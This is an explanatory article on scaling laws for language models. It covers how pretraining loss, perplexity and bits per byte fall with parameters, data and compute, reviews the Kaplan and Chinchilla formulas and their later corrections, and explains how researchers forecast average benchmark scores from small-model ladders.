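# Scaling laws for pretraining loss, average benchmark scores and performance on individual questions in large language models

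## Three measures of a language model: loss, average score and success on one question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most of its training, called pretraining, consists of repeating this prediction over a very large collection of web pages, books and program code.

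A language model's performance after pretraining depends heavily on the scale of the training run. Researchers measure scale by the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable numbers inside the network; the number of training tokens (D); and compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOPs. Compute follows from the other two, because each extra parameter or token adds arithmetic. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "scaling laws" for descriptions of how a model's performance depends on these quantities.

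A language model's "performance" can mean its loss, which is its average error at predicting text, its average score on a test, or its success on one question. As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve and average scores usually rise, but results on a single question, or under a single wording of the instruction, vary widely and sometimes get worse. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this finding in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They called it paradoxical that developers could predict the loss on a broad range of text but not which specific abilities a model would have. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any given day. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

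### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a language model is pretrained. The network starts with random parameters, so its predictions are useless at first. It reads a sequence of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a single number calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how to adjust each parameter slightly to make the actual text more likely, and the process repeats with more text.

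The usual loss is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all T tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave this token based on all the tokens before it. Researchers measure progress by computing the loss on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. For instance, the held-out set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) contains 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and code.

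If each word in the sentence "Birds eat seeds" is one token, a model might give "Birds" a probability of 0.10 as the opening word, "eat" a probability of 0.50 after "Birds", and "seeds" a probability of 0.20 after "Birds eat". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.303, 0.693 and 1.609. They add up to 4.605, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.535. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If the model had given "seeds" a probability of only 0.02, that one poor prediction would have raised the loss to 2.303.

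Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. In the example it is 4.64, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens. Since either number determines the other, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent in proposing perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. The chart that OpenAI published with that proposal shows log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka adds that it measures next-token prediction, not success at solving tasks.

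The loss also measures how compactly text can be stored with the model's help. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, the negative logarithm of a token's probability is the number of bits that a compression program that uses the model needs to store the token. "Birds eat seeds" takes 6.64 bits to store this way, compared with 15 bytes, or 120 bits, as plain text. Dividing 6.64 bits by 15 bytes gives 0.44 bits per byte, a third way of reporting the loss.

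### When two losses are not comparable

Bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Ordinary loss depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model reads the same sentence as five tokens ("Bird", "s", "eat", "seed", "s") and gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first model, 0.01. The total is again 4.605, but dividing by five instead of three gives a loss of 0.921 and a perplexity of 2.51. These figures make the second model seem much better, although its predictions are no better. Both models score 0.44 bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte for comparisons across tokenizers, along with perplexities averaged over words or bytes.

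Bits per byte does not fully remove the effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary, the list of V tokens that a tokenizer can produce. A measure unaffected by the tokenizer would give all such models the same score. But each model's loss is log₂ V bits on every token, so its bits per byte equal log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens but raises the loss on each one, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte were lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Training may shrink such gaps, but a small difference in bits per byte between models with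 different tokenizers is weak evidence that one of them predicts better.

Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and a model has an advantage on a held-out set that resembles its training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on public datasets from different years. They judged that loss on one fixed text could not fairly rank models with different training data, so they used an average over ten benchmarks instead. This made the results noisier, and they tried to reduce the noise by repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training.

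OpenAI avoided part of the problem by measuring 13 of its models on the same held-out set from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that the numbers may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. Without a correction, the later models' per-token loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, and the curve would understate the progress since GPT-4.

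### Base models and post-training

All these losses describe base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into a usable assistant by post-training, which includes instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process reinforces what worked. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, though models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code during that stage.

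The effect on test results can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A close link between loss and test scores in base models can therefore fail to hold in the products that people use.

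### How a benchmark produces a score

A downstream task is any task other than predicting held-out text, such as answering exam questions or writing programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for such tasks. Each problem is called an instance and usually has an accepted answer. The benchmark score is the average result over all instances, and the scoring method determines what counts as a correct response.

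A model can be scored on multiple-choice questions without writing anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo give an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions: which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system? The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D, and the evaluation program compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. With either method, the option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. Answer-text scoring puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. A common variant therefore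 ranks the options by log-probability per character.

Ranking the options discards information about their probabilities. If the probability of "breathing mask" rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while "safety goggles" stays at 0.40, the model's loss on the correct answer falls substantially, but its score on the question remains zero. The two measures can also diverge for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models scored 22.95% with option letters at every vocabulary size because their answer was always the first option, while their bits per byte on the correct letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00.

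Other benchmarks require the model to write its answer. Evaluators usually grade mathematics problems by exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and checks whether it is identical to the accepted one. A correct derivation with a slip in the last line scores zero. For programming problems, evaluators run the model's code against a set of tests. The measure pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt passes, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability 0.2, then pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The same model can look weak or fairly strong depending on how many attempts the evaluators allow.

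### A single answer and a success rate

A model's result on one question depends partly on chance. Models that write their answers usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Training is also partly random, since two runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produce slightly different models. The success rate on a question is the probability of a right answer over repeated attempts or repeated training runs, and a single answer is one random trial with that probability of being right.

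In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how much the training seed affects results on individual questions. They tested BERT, an early family of language models, on a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Two copies of the same model that differed only in the seed of the last training stage disagreed on about 8% of the questions, although their average scores differed by just 0.1 percentage points. In a comparison of one large model with one smaller model, only the large one was right on 7% of the questions and only the smaller one was right on 4.5%, a net gain of 2.5 points for the large model. Most of those differences could have been noise. The researchers therefore defined accuracy on a question as its expected value over training seeds, and estimated it from 50 models of each size (ten pretraining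 runs, each with five versions of the final stage).

Comparing two models on one question can require 50 or more answers from each. Suppose a small model has a success rate of 0.6 on a question and a large one 0.7. If each answers once, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that only the small model is right, which would make the large one look worse. Even with 50 independent answers from each, the standard error of each estimated rate is about 0.07, while the difference between the rates is only 0.1.

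### What an average can hide

In the following example, a small model and a large model take a ten-question test, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Large model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
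| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The score rises from 50% to 70% because the large model gained four questions and lost two. Readers could not learn this from the two percentages, which would be the same with two gains and no losses, or with five gains and three losses. If the table records one answer per question, the losses on questions 4 and 5 may be bad luck. If the large model failed them repeatedly, they would be decaying instances, which are questions on which larger models succeed less often than smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues found that some such instances remain after correcting for noise.

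### Improvement and predictability

"Models get better with scale" can mean three different things. One is that some quantity improves with scale, as the score does in the table. Another is that it improves on every instance, which is false in the table. This second claim is much stronger. If every instance improves, the average must improve too, but the average can also improve while some instances get worse. The same is true of the loss, which is an average over tokens. A larger model can have a lower loss and still give some tokens a smaller probability than its predecessor did.

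The remaining claim is that someone can predict how large the improvement will be. A score can improve unpredictably, for example by climbing steeply at a scale nobody foresaw, and a score that reliably falls as models grow is predictable even though it doesn't improve. A chart of past models on which scores rise with size is therefore evidence of improvement but not of predictability. To show predictability, a researcher has to fit a curve to smaller models and check it against a larger model that was left out of the fit.

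A forecast also holds only for the level at which it was made. Ganguli and colleagues stress that smooth scaling in general does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task. Likewise, a correct forecast that the large model will get seven of the ten questions right does not determine which of the 120 possible sets of seven those will be.

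## How pretraining loss falls with scale

Researchers can forecast the pretraining loss of a large model from the losses of much smaller ones, because loss follows simple formulas over a wide range of scales. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first systematic account of this for language models. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters as

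L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend beyond the measured models. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 when researchers make the best use of each compute budget. With an exponent of 0.050, a hundredfold rise in compute lowers the loss by about 21%.

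The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. The loss on books and Wikipedia articles also fell along with the loss on web text, although the models had trained only on web text.

Taken literally, these formulas imply that the loss can fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must level off before reaching zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

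### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. After the words "She opened the", many next words are plausible, so even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability over them. The model-size term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The data term B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. If only N grows, the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

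Fitting the formula to the measured losses gave the published values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With this α, ten times as many parameters cut the model-size term to 46% of its former value. With this β, ten times as many tokens cut the data term to 52%.

The main evidence for the formula is that it fits the data. Hoffmann and colleagues justified its three terms by splitting a model's error into parts, but theory for simpler settings suggested exponents of about one half, well above the fitted ones. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law.

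The table applies the published constants to two models with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size term | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.311 | 0.163 |
| Loss | 2.18 | 1.94 |

The larger model takes a hundred times as much compute, since it has ten times as many parameters and is trained on ten times as many tokens. This lowers the loss by about 0.25 and the perplexity from 8.9 to 6.9. The part of the loss above E halves, from 0.49 to 0.25. Another hundredfold increase in compute, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, would halve that part again but lower the loss by only 0.12.

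### The best split between parameters and data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Computing the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. Compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives the loss as a function of N alone:

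L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model-size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by about 1% of the left side, and adding 1% more tokens lowers it by about 1% of the right side. Both cost 1% more compute. If the sides differ, shifting compute toward the larger one lowers the loss. Solving for N and D gives

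N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With this split, the model-size term and the data term shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so the loss above the floor is itself a power law in compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published constants make this exponent about 0.154. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays nearly constant when α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out.

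Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split without the formula, by comparing models of many sizes at equal compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's split and 1.94 for Chinchilla's. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a public text collection. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so the split may not explain the whole improvement.

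### Corrected constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula to get E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One cause of the discrepancy was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the original fitting program stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

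With the new constants, the two models in the table have losses of 2.17 and 1.97, so the hundredfold rise in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 instead of 0.25. The best split between parameters and data changes more. With the published constants, the two sides of the balance condition for Chinchilla are 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for data, which would mean it should have been a smaller model trained on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio under those constants is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, both sides are about 0.028 and the best ratio is about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

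### Why the first two studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a very different split. In their results, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times more compute, the model would be 5.4 times larger and train on 1.9 times more data, whereas equal growth would increase both about 3.2 times. Their advice influenced the design of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

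Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. It usually rises during a short warmup and then decays, and the decay lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all models, so the learning rate had barely decayed when they read off a loss partway through. This made short training look worse than it was.

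In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result on two datasets, then changed the method step by step. The table shows the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each step.

| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
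| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction started with an exponent near 0.88, which is what Kaplan and colleagues measured before a correction for batch size (the number of tokens processed per adjustment of the model's weights) lowered it to 0.73. The exponent changed most when the reproduction counted the compute used by the last layer, which converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving that layer out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The original warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed extra data to get past it. The original batches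 were also so large that small models received only a few hundred adjustments.

Matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final version gave an exponent of about 0.50 without any decay. The schedule therefore explains little of the disagreement about the split, although decay does lower the loss itself.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen if the Hoffmann formula were true. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and token positions. These are a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left them out and simulated models in the same size range, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They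 also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The same choices help explain why the exponent for loss against compute was 0.057 in the older study but 0.178 in the refitted Hoffmann formula. The older power law also had no floor, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, including the part that scale cannot remove, while the refitted exponent applies only to the loss above E.

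Porian and colleagues emphasize warmup and tuning more than Pearce and Song do, but both studies trace the problem to small models. A mistake that affects small models more than large ones changes the slope of the fitted line, so the error grows as researchers extend the line to larger compute budgets.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

A scaling law describes the best loss that a model of each size can reach, so badly tuned small models can obscure the law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning is enough. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size). They then fitted the Hoffmann formula to the best losses and tested the fit on models with 268 million parameters.

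With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this many attempts because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At a 7.9% success rate, the chance that every attempt misses is 72% with four attempts, 27% with 16 and about 0.5% with 64. With few attempts, the fitted curve partly reflects luck, most strongly for the smallest models.

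Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws for the loss, even though counting had strongly affected the best split of compute between model size and training data in the earlier studies. Learning-rate decay reduced the law's squared error on the test models by 98%, but a law was recognizable without it. A thorough search is also feasible at this scale, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

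### How far a fitted law extends

Lourie and colleagues tested the formula on models eight times larger than the largest in the fit. Longer extrapolations were less reliable. When they fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different values of E, the loss floor. Small models have losses far above the floor, so their results contain little information about where it is. The two estimates of E from the Chinchilla data, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by 0.13, half the drop in the worked example. E is better treated as a fitted constant than as a measurement of how predictable language is.

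The form of the equation causes errors too. In the Hoffmann formula, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data the model has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact: raising both lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new formula reduces to the Hoffmann formula. On two sets of training runs, the Hoffmann formula had an average error of about 0.8% within the range of the fit. For models beyond that range in both size and data, its error rose to 2.5% on the first set and 5.2% on the second. The new formula reduced these errors to 2.3% and 0.7%. The improvement was clear only on the second set, where the test had just three large runs.

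At a loss of 2, a 5% error is 0.10, which is 40% of the reduction from a hundredfold increase in compute in the worked example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Hoffmann formula fits its original data well, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

### A fixed recipe and fresh data

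A fitted law applies to one training recipe (the network design, optimizer and rules for setting hyperparameters) and one data source. It predicts the average loss over all tokens if a developer keeps both fixed and changes only N and D. A developer's successive models usually differ in recipe and data as well as scale, so the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 do not follow a single law of this kind.

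The constants in the Hoffmann formula need to be refitted for new data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results on C4, a public collection of web text, and obtained E = 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353 for both parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split of compute between parameters and data stayed similar on C4 and on program code, so the rule for dividing compute carries over between datasets better than the predicted loss does.

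The formula also assumes that every training token is new. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With a standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on new text than one with 600 million, because it overfitted the training text. The Hoffmann formula cannot describe this, since more parameters always lower its predicted loss.

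Kim and colleagues restored a smooth decline by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The losses then followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The exponent is three times the one that Hoffmann and colleagues found for parameters. The apparent floor of 3.43 was not a limit set by the text either. Combining the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below it.

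*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) lowered the loss further by changing only the training recipe. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one billion unique training tokens, cutting the batch size from 512 text sequences to 64 reduced the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, and the model kept improving for 20 passes over the data instead of 8. Regrouping the documents before each pass and changing how the model stored and regularized its vocabulary lowered the loss to 2.946. The total drop of 0.18 is close to the 0.20 that a hundredfold increase in compute produces under the corrected Chinchilla constants, although losses on different texts are only roughly comparable.

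## Predicting average benchmark scores from compute or loss

A developer who expects pretraining loss to fall from 2.2 to 2.0 still has to work out how many more benchmark questions the model will answer correctly. Some researchers fit a curve from loss to benchmark score. Others fit a curve from compute directly to the score, compare models that other people have trained, or train a neural network to extrapolate scores from past training runs.

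Researchers report forecast errors in different units. If a model scores 70% and the forecast was 72%, the absolute error is 2 percentage points. The relative error is 2.9% when measured against the 70% accuracy, but 6.7% when measured against the 30% error rate. As with loss, the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target model also matters when comparing errors.

### From loss to an average error rate

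Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They plotted each model's average error rate on 17 tasks against its loss on held-out text from C4, and found that the points followed

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that very weak models approach, and k and γ are positive constants. The second term is the improvement over a very weak model. Lowering the loss by a given amount multiplies this improvement by the same factor, whatever the starting loss. If γ is 1, for example, lowering the loss by 0.5 multiplies the improvement by about 1.65. Because perplexity is e^L, the improvement is a power law in perplexity. The loss cannot fall below its irreducible value E, so the error rate cannot fall below ε − k × e^(−γE).

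To predict the error rate from compute, Gadre and colleagues first predicted the loss with a version of the Hoffmann formula and then used the error curve to convert that loss into an error rate. They fitted the error curve to six models that took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total to train. They then predicted the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six models combined. The table shows the relative error of the predicted error rate for each training dataset.

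| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The average was far more predictable than any of the four single tasks in nearly every case. However, the 0.05% error is partly due to luck. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest of the six models (1.4 billion parameters), the error on the same target rose to 10.64%. A fit that used less than a tenth of the compute was enough to predict the target's loss to within 0.7%.

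Gadre and colleagues also made average scores easier to predict by keeping only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. If all small models score at chance on a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

### Two-stage prediction

The loss on web text covers every subject, so to forecast accuracy on a single benchmark, many researchers use a narrower loss computed only on the benchmark's correct answers. In a two-stage prediction, they forecast this loss from the scale of the training run and then convert it to an accuracy.

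Meta used this method to plan its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta first fitted a linear relation between training compute and the normalized negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, then a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) relating that log-likelihood to accuracy. It fitted the sigmoid to both its small experimental models and the older Llama 2 models, which extended the curve to higher scores because they had used more compute, although they were trained with a different data mix and tokenizer. Meta demonstrated the method on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy.

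Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the idea on more tasks and at lower cost. Their first stage used the Hoffmann formula, but with L as the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. The second used a sigmoid:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The constant a is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. For MMLU the fitted sigmoid was

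Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

A very high loss gives 26%, close to the 25% that a model would get by guessing among four options. A loss of 1.0 gives 36%, 0.8 gives 48% and 0.62 gives 63%.

The "ladder" in the title is a set of 16 small models. Bhagia and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the first formula to the finished models. For the second they also used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), for a total of about 1,400 data points. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

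The eight tasks were multiple-choice tests scored on the answer text. Besides MMLU and the two ARC sets, they covered everyday scenes (HellaSwag), physical and social common sense (PIQA and Social IQa), general common sense (CommonsenseQA) and elementary science (OpenBookQA). The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points. The last column gives a measure of noise, the standard deviation of accuracy over the last ten checkpoints of one of the largest ladder models.

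| Task | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model | Checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.40 |

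The errors were about 2 points or less on four tasks, but across all tasks they averaged 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On both ARC sets, the first stage predicted too high a loss, so the second stage predicted too low an accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder for a model with 32 billion parameters, the errors were larger, but they again tended to be smaller on the less noisy tasks.

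A smaller ladder would have been less accurate. For MMLU and the 7-billion-parameter target, the full ladder used 3.2% of the target's compute, and its prediction had a relative error of 1.3%. With 0.1% of the target's compute, the error was about 12%.

The best choice of intermediate loss is less clear. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with the ordinary loss on C4, the average error fell to about 2 points for the smaller target and 3 for the larger. They still recommend the task-specific loss, because it gave smaller errors on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two tests with the most questions, and because C4 may have little in common with a new task.

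The second stage needs small models that do better than chance. With option-letter scoring, small models perform at chance on MMLU, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the second stage to checkpoints of the target models. That reduced the error to 0.3 and 0.4 points, but only once one target had completed 50% of its training and the other 25%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a two-stage forecast made without such checkpoints. The small models' accuracy was still at its floor, so the forecast was essentially flat at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

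When small models score above chance, two-stage forecasts can be very accurate for a group of tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies the two stages separately to each of 17 tasks, averages the predicted scores and rescales the result to estimate CORE. CORE is an average over a larger set of tasks, with scores adjusted so that chance counts as zero. For a model left out of every fit, the predicted CORE score was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865.

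### Direct prediction from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, removed the intermediate loss. For models with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they proposed

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the benchmark score, between 0 and 1, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. A larger A means a given score takes more compute, and α sets how quickly the score approaches 1. Solving for Q gives Q = e^(−A/C^α), an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises and then levels off.

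On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses scores well above 0. Krajewski and colleagues therefore rescaled those scores before fitting:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

They estimated Q_random from ten very small models. Q_random is about 0.25 on a test with four options per question, so a raw accuracy of 70% becomes a corrected score of 0.60.

Suppose the corrected score is 0.60 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 0.75 at 10²¹ FLOPs. The negative natural logarithms of the two scores are 0.5108 and 0.2877. Under the formula, ten times more compute divides this quantity by 10^α, so

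10^α = 0.5108 / 0.2877 = 1.776, and α = log₁₀ 1.776 ≈ 0.25

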